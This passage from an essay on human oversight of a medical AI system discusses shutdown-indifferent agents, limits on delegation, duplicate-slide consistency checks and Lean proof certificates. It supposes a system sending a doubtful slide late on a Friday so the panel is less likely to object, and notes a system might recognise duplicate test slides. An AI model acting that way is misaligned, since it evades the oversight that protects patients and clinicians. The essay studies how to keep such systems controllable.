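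Carissa Cullen, Thornley and other researchers have trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid, where they can press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to choose at random between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that a longer game often has more coins, so there is no limit to how many coins an agent that doesn't care about length can miss by ignoring the button. Thorstad compares such an agent to a man who reasons that he would be richer if he didn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

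The loss may be acceptable in a hospital, because if a programme would do more good by running for another month, the staff can extend it without the system having to arrange this. The proposal has a different gap, which is that the agent may have a strong preference about whether the panel blocks a particular treatment, even though it has none about when people shut it down. It could send the pathologists a doubtful slide late on a Friday, when they are least likely to object.

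### Deciding what to hand over

The hospital can also limit which decisions the system makes, so that there is less to stop. Herrmann and colleagues find that people can reasonably delegate a particular kind of decision under far weaker conditions than delegating everything would require. They compare how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning the options it has.

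In one of their examples, Alice has a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and she can open it or leave it shut. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she should open it. Bob knows more than she does, because he has learned one of the two amounts that *aren't* in the box. If he had Alice's values, she would get 2.33 on average by letting him decide. But suppose Bob either gets a bonus of 4 or pays a penalty of 3 for opening the box, and Alice doesn't know which. The bonus leads him to sometimes open the box when he should leave it shut, and the penalty has the opposite effect. Letting him decide now gets her only 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself even though Bob is better informed.

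In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can also open two good boxes that she can't reach. He averages 1.9 per box and she averages 0.67, so she should delegate to him even if he charges a modest fee. Herrmann and colleagues note that greater reach can also make things much worse if it includes bad options. A hospital might let the system order further tests by itself but require a doctor's signature for surgery. It could also deny the system access to the panel's records, the staff rota and its own permissions. The staff don't need to know more medicine than the system to enforce these limits.

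### Checks that don't require superior knowledge

People can sometimes detect a fault without knowing the right answer. For example, the hospital could submit the same slide twice, once marked for review by the panel and once for automatic treatment. If the system gives different answers, something is wrong, even if no pathologist can say which answer is correct. Suppose the system classifies 5% of slides differently when they are marked for automatic treatment. With 100 pairs of slides, the chance of seeing at least one difference is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. But the system may recognise the duplicates, and the test can't detect errors that the system makes every time, though patients' later health can reveal some of those.

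Mathematics has a much stronger check, because checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This takes no insight into the problem, and no author, however brilliant or dishonest, can get the kernel to skip a step.

AI systems made this check important in 2026 by proving results that human experts had failed to prove. Aaronson (2026) reported in May that a Google DeepMind system had settled nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and written its proofs in Lean. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results from an internal model that also wrote a Lean version of each argument. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices. Cook (2026) points out in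 *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that in September OpenAI released a Lean proof together with its ordinary proof of a famous result about the equations that describe flowing fluids. Until very recently, writing such formal proofs was extremely tedious.

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. This can be much less work than reading the proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, someone checking the translation of OpenAI's ten advances has 12 formal statements to read instead of 249 pages.

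Those few statements need careful reading, because formal definitions can differ from ordinary ones. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero. A statement can also be correct and still not answer the reader's question. OpenAI explains that in its result about fluids, a smooth external force acts on the fluid while the fluid's speed grows without limit. Someone who wants to know what a fluid does when nothing pushes it has to notice the force in the statement, because the kernel would accept a valid proof about either case.

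A certificate doesn't give people the system's understanding either. Henry Yuen, who works on one of the ten problems, complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the written proof introduces its crucial idea deep in the paper without highlighting it, and that the Lean version gives him no understanding. He can be sure that the theorem is true without seeing why. That may be enough for people who only have to decide whether to rely on a result, but not understanding it makes it harder for them to notice that they should have asked for a different one.

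A hospital could protect its right to stop the system by demanding a formal proof that the software always halts a drug pump when the panel sends a stop command. Its engineers would have to check that the statement being proved describes the real pump, but they wouldn't have to find or follow the proof.

The system couldn't prove in the same way that a patient is ill, because the statement would need a formal definition of "diseased". If the definition lists three features of the patient's cells, the kernel can certify that the recorded measurements satisfy it, but not that the measurements are accurate or that those features constitute the disease.
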